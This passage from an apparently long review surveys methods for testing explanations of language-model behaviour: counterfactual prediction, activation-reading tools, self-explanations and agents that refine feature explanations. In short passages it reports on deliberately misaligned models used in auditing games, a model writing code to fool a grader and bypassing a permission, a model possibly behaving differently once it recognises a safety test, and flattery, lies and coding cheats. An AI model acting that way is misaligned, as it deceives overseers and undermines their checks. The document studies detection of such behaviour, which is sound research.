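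Explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. They also raised the volunteers' average confidence substantially, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

| How the altered question was made | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
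| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Relevant fact added | 76% | 82% |
| Key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| "All", "most" or "some" changed | 82% | 84% |

Each row covers only 100 questions, so the differences between gains are uncertain, but the differences in difficulty are much larger. A researcher who only reversed assumptions would conclude that the model was nearly unpredictable, while one who only replaced key words would find it fairly easy to predict.

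The volunteers' comments help explain why the gain was small. Explanations were useful when they gave a rule that applied directly to the new question, but were little help when the answer was already easy to guess or when the question changed a condition the explanation did not cover. They could also distract volunteers. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. After reading it, the volunteer changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

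The language models appeared to gain far more, about 31 points for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger. These gains are not directly comparable with the volunteers' because the models could decline to guess and the volunteers could not. On one type of question, the weaker model's accuracy without explanations was 40.5 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, which suggests that it often declined. Some of its gain may therefore come from answering more often. The models matched the volunteers' predictions only about 60 per cent of the time, so they were poor substitutes for people in this experiment.

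### Predictors that solve the task themselves

A predictor may get the answer right without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in ConSim, a framework Poché and colleagues introduced a year earlier. ConSim explains a text classifier's behaviour across a whole dataset instead of around one answer. A typical classifier reads a short biography and predicts the person's profession. The predictor sees the concepts that influence the classifier and some of its past decisions, then predicts its decisions on new biographies.

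Half of the test texts were ones the classifier got wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. Yet predictors given only the names of the possible answers scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even a predictor that matched all of the classifier's correct answers would need to match 40 per cent of its mistakes to reach 0.7 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Apparently, the same texts were confusing for both the predictors and the classifier. Adding explanations improved the scores little. One method described "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another with "scholarship" and "professor", but both scored 0.712 on a task that included dentists.

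ConSim can replace the answer names with labels such as "Class_1", which should force the predictor to rely on the explanation. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They wrote an explanation that revealed only which label stood for which profession. It outscored every real explanation method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

They recommend including this kind of label-revealing explanation as a baseline, testing more of the model's mistakes, and choosing tasks that the predictor cannot easily solve alone. Explanations helped most clearly on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance. The predictors in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger predictors might use explanations better.

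Measuring accuracy with and without the explanation removes the predictor's own knowledge from the score. The predictor may still ignore the explanation, however, so a gain near zero does not show that the explanation was useless. Mayne and colleagues' datasets reduce this problem because the models often answered the questions incorrectly. GPT-5.2, for example, was right on about two thirds of the questions with known outcomes, so a predictor could not do well just by giving the correct answers.

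### Answers that vary from run to run

The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* objects that a prediction may also fail by chance, because a model's answers can vary between runs. The model's explanations can vary too.

Mayne and colleagues estimated how much of the error this variation could cause by asking two models the same altered questions many times. If a model answers "yes" in seven runs out of ten, no predictor can expect to be right about a single run more than 70 per cent of the time. They calculated how well an ideal predictor would do if it always chose the model's most common answer. Its NSG would be 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, compared with measured values of 35.6 and 34.9 per cent. Its accuracy would be about 94 and 97 per cent, compared with the 81 per cent that real predictors reached with explanations. Variation therefore explains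 only a minority of the errors for these two models.

The average does not show whether a change in any one answer was due to chance. Mayne and colleagues recorded one answer per question from each model, so GPT-5.2's changed answer in the driving dilemma could have been chance. That is less likely because Claude Opus 4.5 changed its answer in the same way, but only repeated runs of both versions of the dilemma could show how reliably the models switch.

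Repeated runs would also let researchers test explanations that express uncertainty. In a dilemma with five deaths on either side, GPT-5.2's explanation described its choice as arbitrary. A single answer can neither confirm nor refute this. If it is true, the model should choose each option fairly often over many runs, and swapping the sexes should not change those frequencies. Mayne and colleagues suggest having the predictor forecast such frequencies instead of a single answer.

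According to *From Plausible to Actionable*, trivial changes such as removing a comma can also alter a model's answer, so an altered question might change the answer through its wording alone. Using the same template for both questions limits this risk. Mayne and colleagues also reworded the instructions for three datasets, for example by addressing Qwen3-32B as a physician or a cardiologist instead of a diagnosis assistant. NSG stayed between 26 and 30 per cent, though individual answers may still have changed. A direct check would be to include paraphrases that keep every relevant detail and count how often the answer changes when the explanation implies it should not.

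## Counterfactual experiments on unexpected behaviour in real conversations

When a chatbot does something odd in a long conversation, there is no short list of details that could have mattered, as there is for a question about a patient's record. In *Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues introduce CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that finds odd behaviour in real conversations and runs experiments to discover its cause. They used the results to test three tools that read a model's activations, and none of them improved the forecasts of a predictor that could already read the conversation.

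### From an odd response to a tested cause

CHIVE has four steps:

1. The subject model answers each prompt 30 times. About 91 per cent of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The rest involve system prompts or tools.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the 30 responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is from 1 to 5. A behaviour goes forward if it scores at least 3 and occurs in at least 30 per cent of the responses. Opus also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour in a single response, and this question stays fixed from then on.
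3. An Opus agent looks for the cause by running 5 to 15 experiments, each with a different edit to the prompt. The subject model answers each edited prompt another 30 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the fixed question to every response. This gives a rate to compare with the original one.
4. A separate judge reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the agent's explanation. The judge is another run of Opus 4.6, so it may share some of the investigator's blind spots.

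At 2026 prices, a full investigation costs about two dollars.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining an animation script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function takes a random number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by max, rounds down and adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, even after working through the arithmetic correctly. These are the agent's experiments:

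| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| "max" and "min" become "a" and "b" | 3% |
| "max" and "min" become "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| "max" and "min" become "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| "max" and "min" become "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Only "max" changes, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" changes, to "offset" | 7% |
| The function appears without the rest of the script | 93% |
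| A comment explains what each parameter does | 73% |
| The user asks Gemma to find bugs | 43% |

With the names "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. Names that suggest an upper and lower limit evidently cause Gemma's error, and the rest of the script contributes little.

The agent's written report is less reliable than its experiments. In the report, the agent claims to have refuted the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out a bug in order to seem helpful. But asking for bugs halved the error rate, so the request clearly mattered, whatever the reason.

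### Claims with measured answers

Karvonen and colleagues use the measured outcomes as ground truth rather than the written explanations, because they expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or to leave out important causes. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by at most 15.

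By this rule, the claim about renaming the parameters to "a" and "b" is true, and a claim about the explanatory comment would be false. The request to find bugs moved the rate by between 40 and 50 points, so a claim about it would count as neither true nor false. The gap between the two limits is useful because the measurements are noisy. With 30 responses to each version of a prompt, the standard error of the difference can reach 13 points.

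These labels do not depend on whether the investigator understood the behaviour, because a mistaken theory can still lead to a valid experiment. The false claims are fairly hard to reject because each describes a cause the investigator thought worth testing. Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims. The model that describes the edits does not receive their results.

Three filters then reduce the set of claims. One removes between a third and two thirds of them because their mechanism is vague, such as the claim that a mixture of story elements makes a certain character name more likely. Another repeats each experiment from its description and drops the roughly 10 per cent that fail to reproduce, often because the effect depended on exact wording. The last removes edits that changed more than one thing, about another 10 per cent. For Gemma, filtering and balancing true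 and false claims reduced the set from 4,433 claims to 1,294.

The behaviours left after filtering are probably more predictable than odd behaviour in general. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated the tool comparison without the filters, scores fell by a few points, but the tools still did not help.

### Three tools that read activations

The predictor in the main experiment was Claude Opus 4.8. It read the conversation and a claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition it had nothing else to go on. In the other conditions it could also make up to five calls to one of these tools:

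- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The predictor chooses a passage and asks a question about it.
- A natural language autoencoder writes a free description of the activation at each token the predictor selects. Its training rewards descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the 15 most active features at each selected token, with an automatically written explanation of each.

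The last condition tests whether the feature explanations scored one at a time in earlier sections are useful in practice. An explanation might predict a feature's activations well and still not help someone understand a response.

The scores below are AUCs, which here means the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more probable than a random false one. All use Gemma 3 27B as the subject model.

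| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool beat the baseline for any of the three predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also didn't improve Opus's predictions about a second subject model, Qwen3-8B, whether or not Qwen reasoned before answering.

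Poor use of the tools could explain a result like this, and Karvonen and colleagues tried hard to rule this out. They varied the number of calls and the number of tokens per call, rewrote the prompts by hand, and ran Claude Fable 5 overnight to try to improve the prompts and settings for each tool. None of these changes produced a gain. The result is somewhat more credible because the researchers were testing their own work. Karvonen led the development of activation oracles, and the other three are among the developers of natural language autoencoders.

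### Cause and effect without the link

The tool outputs usually described the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but both were normally already visible in the conversation. The outputs almost never addressed whether that part of the prompt caused the behaviour, which was the information the predictor needed.

Karvonen and colleagues measured how often the natural language autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated the causal link. They used a language model as judge and manually checked the outputs it flagged. The outputs stated the link for three of 479 true claims, or 0.6 per cent. Searching the descriptions of every token in the conversation raised the figure to only 1.2 per cent, so bad choices of token do not explain the low rate.

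The judge found weaker hints supporting the link in 47 per cent of true claims, but also in 30 per cent of false ones. On their own, these hints predicted whether a claim was true with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for a predictor that read the conversation. Adding the hints to that predictor's forecast changed its score by 0.001.

The tools did change the predictor's answers. With the natural language autoencoder, it changed its yes-or-no verdict on 16 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, and more than four fifths of these changes were towards "no effect". Its accuracy therefore fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones. When the descriptions did not mention a proposed cause, the predictor seems to have treated this as evidence that it had no effect.

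Two cases fit this reading. In the first, a user wanted a small model for building a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text. The predictor had to judge the claim that adding a requirement to answer in natural language would change the recommendation. The descriptions contained nothing about which models can generate text, so the predictor lowered its probability for the claim from 0.50 to 0.25. The lower probability was more accurate, since Gemma kept recommending models of the same kind.

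In the second case, a user asked for a script introduction based on the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". Gemma wrote about the actor's secret gifts to charity. The descriptions at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television programme, so the predictor again lowered its probability, from 0.34 to 0.20. This time it was wrong, because replacing "Crew" with "Fans" made the charity story disappear.

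Sometimes the descriptions misled the predictor. In one conversation, Gemma was using tools for the streaming site Twitch and filled in the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor answered that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had identified that default as the only place the name appeared, and had slightly favoured the correct answer.

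### Implanted behaviours and interventions

All three tools had done well in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and an agent tries to uncover it. For example, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated a deliberately misaligned model in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Agents with the autoencoder were better at finding the root cause of the misalignment than agents without it, and could do so even without seeing the training data that caused it.

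Karvonen and colleagues think the difference comes from whether the cause is in the prompt. Narrow training tends to leave traces in a model's activations that are unrelated to the current prompt. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, one successful strategy is to read its activations just as its reply begins and look for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is normally an ordinary part of the prompt, such as the name "max", so a tool that detects "max" gives the predictor no new information.

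This explanation is plausible. It would account for the tools' poor performance, but it would also limit how far the auditing results apply, because someone who wants to know why an ordinary model misread a function has no foreign concept to look for.

CHIVE's rules also excluded interventions. A predictor that could edit the prompt would be running the experiment it was supposed to forecast, and one that could change activations would come close to doing so. The null result therefore covers only tools that read activations. The causal link may be absent from activations, in which case finding it requires studying the network's weights or circuits, or it may be present but missed by current tools.

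Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, show that interventions can reveal influences that models' responses often don't mention. They gave two models accounts of moral disputes, with and without the remark "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think". The remark lowered DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's agreement with the community's verdict from 72.3 to 62.5 per cent, but a search of 500 responses found 113 that acknowledged it. For Gemma-4-E4B, agreement fell from 76.2 to 72.6 per cent, and the search found four acknowledgements.

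To find where the remark had its effect, Im and colleagues kept a response fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts. They then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying them only at the question and at filler tokens, such as line breaks and punctuation, removed 16 per cent of the difference in probabilities for Gemma and 19 per cent for DeepSeek. Copying them at the same number of random tokens removed much less.

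So interventions can locate an influence that the text barely mentions. But the method requires both versions of the prompt, so someone must already have thought of the edit and be able to run it. The method helps explain how an edit takes effect, whereas CHIVE's predictors had to predict whether an edit would have any effect.

Another limitation is that nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach. Some edits may have effects that can't be predicted without testing them. If 0.81 were close to the maximum, no tool could have added much. Karvonen and colleagues partly addressed this on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, by keeping only the claims on which the baseline predictor had been unsure. The baseline score fell from 0.87 to 0.78, and the tools still gave no improvement. This makes it less likely that the tools failed to help because scores were near the maximum, but does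 not rule it out.

### The test as a proxy

Doing well on CHIVE's claims has no practical value in itself, because anyone who can use the subject model can run the edit and see the result. Karvonen and colleagues argue that any checkable test of explanations will have this problem, because interpretability tools are most valuable when nothing else can check their output. The best available option is a proxy, made up of questions that have the same form as the uncheckable ones but whose answers researchers can measure. On this argument, success on the proxy would be a reason to trust a tool more in the cases that matter, and failure would be a bad sign.

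How bad a sign this is depends on how similar CHIVE's cases are to those in Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Anthropic uses these tools in those reports. The blog post for *Would this change your answer?* acknowledges that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simpler than those in system cards, which include a model writing code to fool a grader. More sophisticated behaviour might have clearer internal representations. System cards also tend to make claims about what a model believed, such as that it viewed bypassing a permission as legitimate.

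However, such claims often imply a prediction without stating it. For example, the permission claim is reassuring only if the model would have held back if it had seen the bypass as illegitimate. The post concludes that causal claims based on these tools should count only as "suggestive evidence" for now.

Samuel Marks, a co-author of the paper, defends the tools further in a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. He calls the test fair and counts the result against the tools, but says he expects them to help more when the relevant experiment is very hard to run. Suppose a model refrains from causing serious harm because it has recognised, without saying so, that it is in a safety test. The obvious experiment is to make the scenario more realistic, but it is hard to give a model a convincing opportunity to kill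 someone. CHIVE cannot include such cases, since all its labels come from edits that someone could make.

Marks still thought the tools might have helped with some of CHIVE's less obvious causes. For example, Qwen3-8B had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30. A tool could in principle have shown that the model gave unusual weight to the first position. Another commenter suggested that lists in training data may often begin with the best item, so choosing the first might involve little processing for a tool to detect.

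*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tested ways of detecting more serious behaviour in Qwen3.6-27B, namely flattery, lies and cheating on coding tasks. Activation oracles had an average AUC of 0.796, and a stronger outside model that read only the transcript had 0.828. This suggests that the simplicity of CHIVE's behaviours is not the whole explanation. But the oracles were tested alone, so the comparison does not show whether they would have helped a model that could also read the transcript.

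### What a reader of the transcript already knows

Without a transcript-only baseline, a tool may get credit for revealing information that was already in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all of their quantitative tests, which they use to compare autoencoders with one another. The blog post says that most system card case studies also lack this baseline, so it is generally impossible to tell how much the tools contributed.

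Defenders of these tools often say they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which other methods can then check. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural language autoencoder had pointed to a cause. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool's descriptions led researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated but the replies were still in a foreign language. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three hypotheses in at least 60 per cent of attempts.

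This weakens the defence but doesn't refute it, because the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes and may have emphasised details that pointed to them. A tool can also be useful if it moves the right hypothesis from third place to first. For the Russian reply, one of the two models ranked the published cause first in nine of ten attempts, but the other did so in only three.

### Self-explanations in tables and in conversations

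CHIVE's claims can also be used to test models' explanations of their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B why they had behaved as they did, then gave the answers to five predictors, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8. Without special training, neither model gave explanations that improved predictions beyond those made from the conversation alone. Yet Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations helped for all 18 models they tested, removing 11 to 37 per cent of prediction errors.

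Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the type of task may explain this. A row in a table has about ten details, and Mayne and colleagues changed at most two of them, so an explanation that names age as the deciding factor has a good chance of being relevant to the change. CHIVE's conversations can run to more than a thousand tokens, so an explanation may be true without mentioning the part the edit changes.

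It probably also matters that CHIVE selects behaviour that seems strange, since strange behaviour often has causes that nobody would offer as a reason. For example, someone explaining the choice of *Phineas and Ferb* would naturally say that it was popular, rather than that it was first on the list. The tabular questions leave less room for such causes, because a fixed template keeps the order and wording of the details the same.

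The baselines also differ. Predictors in the tabular study saw only the question and the model's final answer, so the explanation was their only information about the model's reasons. CHIVE's predictors saw the whole response, which might already include the model's working, as it did for randomNum, so an explanation written afterwards had less to add.

Predictor strength is a less likely explanation for the different results. Mayne and colleagues used mostly small and mid-sized predictors, which have more to gain from explanations, but CHIVE's weaker predictors did not benefit from the untrained models' explanations either.

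The two results also conflict less than they appear to. Mayne and colleagues got nearly the same benefit, within 2 to 4 percentage points, from explanations by models in other families that had given the same answer. So another capable model could have supplied most of what helped their predictors, and a strong predictor with the full conversation may be able to supply it for itself.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time. A simple next step would be to hide the response from CHIVE's predictors and show them only the prompt, the behaviour and the claim. If self-explanations then helped, the difference in baselines would explain at least part of the conflict.

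## Revising an explanation after a failed test

A failed prediction shows that an explanation is wrong, and it often gives a clue to the right one. CHIVE's investigating agent ran several experiments on a behaviour before it settled on a cause. Agents that explain neurons and features similarly test an explanation, look at its mistakes, rewrite it and test again.

An explanation that is too broad needs a further condition. Missed activations are harder to interpret, because the explanation may be too narrow or the unit may respond to two separate patterns. The missed inputs usually help to decide which. The explainer should widen the explanation if one natural description covers both the old and the missed inputs, and add a second pattern if the missed inputs have a theme of their own.

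Several revisions will usually repair the same mistakes, so the next round needs inputs on which those revisions disagree.

### Counterexamples written from the explanation

OpenAI's 2023 project included an early version of this test-and-revise loop. GPT-4 wrote sentences to fit an existing explanation of a neuron, and Bills and colleagues recorded how the neuron responded to them. GPT-4 then revised the explanation using the results, and scores rose.

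For example, GPT-4 first explained one neuron as responding to compass directions and ordinal numbers. The neuron did not activate on "third", "eastward" or "southwest", so GPT-4 narrowed the explanation to the word "Fourth". The new explanation was more accurate but too narrow, because the neuron also activated on a few other words. The method was unlikely to find those words, since sentences written to fit an explanation mainly show when it is too broad.

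### Two rounds on one feature

Suppose a feature fires on some uses of "stop", and an agent starts with the explanation "the word stop". The numbers here are invented. In the first round, the agent writes 12 sentences containing "stop" and 12 matching sentences that use "halt" or "end" instead. The feature fires on four of the "stop" sentences and none of the others, so precision is one third and the explanation is too broad. All four sentences contain "don't stop", while the other eight "stop" sentences have no negation.

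At least three revised explanations fit these results. The feature might fire on "stop" after "don't", after any verb ending in "n't", or after any negation. For round two, the agent writes 12 sentences on which these explanations make different predictions and 12 controls such as "The bus stop isn't closed", in which the negation comes after "stop".

| Sentences | After "don't" | After any "n't" | After any negation | What the feature does |
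|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with "won't stop" | off | fires | fires | fires on all 4 |
| 4 with "will not stop" | off | off | fires | fires on all 4 |
| 4 with "never stop" | off | off | fires | stays off |
| 12 controls | off | off | off | stays off |
| Correct predictions | 16 of 24 | 20 of 24 | 20 of 24 | |

The explanations "after any n't" and "after any negation" get the same score, but the first misses "will not stop" and the second wrongly includes "never stop". The agent therefore writes "stop after a verb negated with not or n't", which is right about all 24 sentences. But the agent wrote this explanation to fit those sentences, so the perfect score is not evidence for it.

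The new explanation is right about 35 of 40 fresh sentences, so the score to report is 88 per cent. Suppose all five errors are missed activations on "f-stop", a camera setting. A single rule covering both camera settings and negated verbs would be too vague to be useful, so the agent adds "f-stop" as a second pattern. Because the agent used the 40 sentences to revise the explanation, it needs another fresh set for the next score.

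### Agents that design their own tests

MAIA, a 2024 agent for image models, was an early system that chose its own experiments. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a model that combines tools to find or create images, observe the response and refine its explanation.

SAGE applies the same idea to the features of language models. It uses GPT-5 in four roles. An explainer reads the ten excerpts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four explanations. A designer writes text to test each one, an analyser examines the activations, and a reviewer accepts, rejects or refines the explanation. The reviewer can also keep the explanation for now and ask for a different test, which is useful when the test sentence may have been flawed.

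The loop stops when SAGE has accepted or rejected every explanation, or after a maximum number of turns. A final review can lead to more tests, but after three reviews SAGE must write its conclusion.

Neuronpedia, a public website of feature explanations, described one Qwen3-4B feature as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". For a feature about locks in computer code, it tested "He turned the lock on the door" and found that the feature did not respond to everyday locks.

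Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's single-pass method on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models. They measured how often sentences written from an explanation activated the feature to at least half its highest known level. Averaged over the 12 layers, the rate was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia. They also measured the correlation between predicted and real activations on held-out excerpts. SAGE's average correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.64 for Neuronpedia, a smaller gain that ranged from zero to 0.18 in individual layers.

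The gain on the first test is probably larger because SAGE's loop keeps explanations from which GPT-5 can write activating sentences, which is almost exactly what that test measures. Prediction on held-out excerpts is a more independent check, so the smaller gain is the better estimate of how much the explanations improved. Raising the number of starting explanations from 5 to 15 increased the correlation only from 0.648 to 0.667.

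FeatureExplainer, the system from Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, writes 12 activating inputs and 12 near misses for each explanation. It scores every candidate explanation in seven ways, including detection, fuzzing, a model's rating of the explanation and the gap in activation between the two sets of inputs. It then ranks the candidates on each measure and averages the ranks. The measure on which an explanation does worst guides its revision. For example, a poor detection score suggests that the explanation is too broad.

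FeatureExplainer stops when three conditions hold: the same explanation ranks first in two consecutive rounds, its average rank improves by less than half a place, and new near misses reveal no further errors. Otherwise it continues to a fixed limit, such as five rounds.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked each feature's single-pass explanation against the explanations from up to four rounds of refinement. A refined explanation ranked first for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

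These win rates don't establish that refinement makes explanations better on average. If one original and four refined explanations were equally good and ranked by chance, a refined one would still come first 80 per cent of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that figure, and the Claude result covers only 60 features. With GPT-4o mini, the original won 37 per cent of the time, almost twice the 20 per cent expected by chance.

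Individual cases are more persuasive. For the feature that responded to informal French, the single-pass explanation, which was about technology and troubleshooting, ranked last of five explanations. The other four were refinements, and all of them mentioned French. An agent can evidently find a condition that a single pass missed, but one example does not show how often this happens.

### Splitting an explanation into several patterns

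For some neurons, revising a single description isn't enough. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) first splits the explanation into parts, then refines each part separately. GPT-4o writes broad drafts from the texts that activate a neuron and breaks them into single conditions, each beginning "This neuron activates when". A clustering program groups conditions with similar meanings and picks the most central one from each group.

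GPT-4o then rewrites each of these explanations eight times per round. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for the task predicts the neuron's activations from each rewrite, and the rewrite whose predictions correlate best with the actual activations is kept. The process ends when the score stops improving or after five rounds. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds.

Refinement raised the average correlation by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.334 to 0.390, and in one layer of Gemma 2 2B from 0.517 to 0.619. Both versions in this comparison split the explanation, so the gain is due to rewriting, and the comparison does not measure the value of splitting.

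NeuronScope found about five patterns per neuron in Llama and between two and three in Gemma and Qwen, but some of these patterns overlap heavily. For example, an earlier method described one Llama neuron as responding to particular American cities, including Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near the name of a university. NeuronScope produced three explanations for this neuron: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any town in the world. Each explanation fully or almost fully includes the one before it, so they look more like three guesses at one pattern than three separate patterns.

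Splitting an explanation into several can also lose patterns. In a worked example from Liu and colleagues, the first draft of an explanation is that a neuron responds to words such as "calculate" and "compute". The six final explanations cover comment symbols, plus signs and unfinished code, but not calculation.

FeatureExplainer has a stricter rule for splitting, and reports several patterns only if at least two explanations with different meanings score well and neither beats the other on every measure. For one such feature, the explanations "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" were nearly tied after refinement.

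A long enough list of patterns can fit any set of examples, since the explainer could add one pattern for each example. Each added pattern also brings its own false positives. If each of five patterns wrongly fits 1 per cent of ordinary texts, the list could wrongly fit up to 5 per cent. A new pattern is worth keeping only if it improves predictions on inputs that were not used to find it.

### Overfitting to the tests

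An agent that sees its mistakes can remove them by adding exceptions to its explanation. One of SAGE's explanations lists "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" as words that activate a feature, and excludes "Ingolstadt", "Amsterdam" and "hamster". This may accurately describe an odd feature, or it may be little more than a record of the words SAGE tried. The explanation refers to the letters "mstr" and "msta", but it is unclear whether it covers the town of Helmstadt. Finding out whether the spelling matters would require testing new words.

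Even an agent that never sees individual mistakes can overfit by choosing the explanation with the best score. Suppose all candidates are equally accurate, each right on 80 per cent of all inputs, and each test has 24 inputs. If luck affects each candidate's score independently, the best of five candidates will score 89 per cent on average. The best of 40, the number of rewrites NeuronScope can produce in five rounds, will average 95 per cent.

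Choosing the highest-scoring candidate always inflates the winning score. The effect is smaller for real candidates because they have similar wording and are often tested on the same inputs, so their errors overlap. NeuronScope chooses among rewrites using texts that the explainer has not seen, so the explainer can't copy them. If it also computes the final score on those texts, part of the reported gain could still be luck.

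A safer design uses three sets of inputs. The explainer writes from the first set, the agent uses the second to revise and choose between explanations, and the researchers use the third only once the explanation is final. They should test the single-pass explanation on the third set too.

### An agent that did no better than a single pass

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent produces better explanations when it is free to experiment. They tested this on circuits, small groups of components that carry out a particular task inside a network. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information from one token to another. In the best-known task, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

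Human researchers had already published explanations of all six circuits. Each circuit had 8 to 64 components, sorted into two to seven groups by function. The agent, Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of the components and had to explain each one.

The agent could see which tokens a head attended to and which next words the head's output suggested. It could also write new prompts and copy a component's activation from one prompt into another. In each round, it reviewed its results, stated three to five hypotheses and chose its next experiments. It stopped when it gave a final answer without requesting another experiment. On average, it took 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

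For comparison, the same model explained each component in a single pass, from a fixed set of results on ten prompts. GPT-5 then matched every explanation to one of the published descriptions. The agent and the single pass did about equally well, and their explanations came fairly close to the published answers but did not consistently agree with them.

The agent's experiments were often sensible. For example, it replaced Mary and John with a company and a client to find out whether a head dealt with people or with grammatical roles. Haklay and colleagues regard this ability to test and refine hypotheses as a key advantage that a comparison of final answers ignores. They may be right, but if the better process led to better explanations, the final answers should have shown some of the benefit. The matching test may have been too coarse to detect it, since in one task GPT-5 had only two published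 descriptions to choose from.

The published answers were also unreliable. Human researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this label. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the label.

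In other cases, Claude may have recalled the published answer. When asked directly, without any experiments, it listed heads from the circuit in the Mary and John task and described their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the circuit. The problem was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper. For another circuit, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

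The researchers tested how much Claude depended on memory by mixing the results of its experiments with randomly shuffled results. Accuracy dropped substantially when more than 70 per cent of the mixture was noise, so Claude was not simply reciting what it remembered. With less noise, accuracy barely changed, either because the real pattern was still visible or because Claude filled the gaps from memory.

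Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swap the weights that decide where a head attends (KQ) separately from those that decide what it passes on (OV). The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

d(h₁, h₂) = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much each swap changes the model's next-token probabilities.

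They then check whether heads in the same group are close together. If a is a head's average distance to the rest of its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b).

A score near 1 means that the head fits its group well, and a negative score means that it is closer to another group. These are the average scores for the five circuits in the comparison:

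| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups | Single-pass groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
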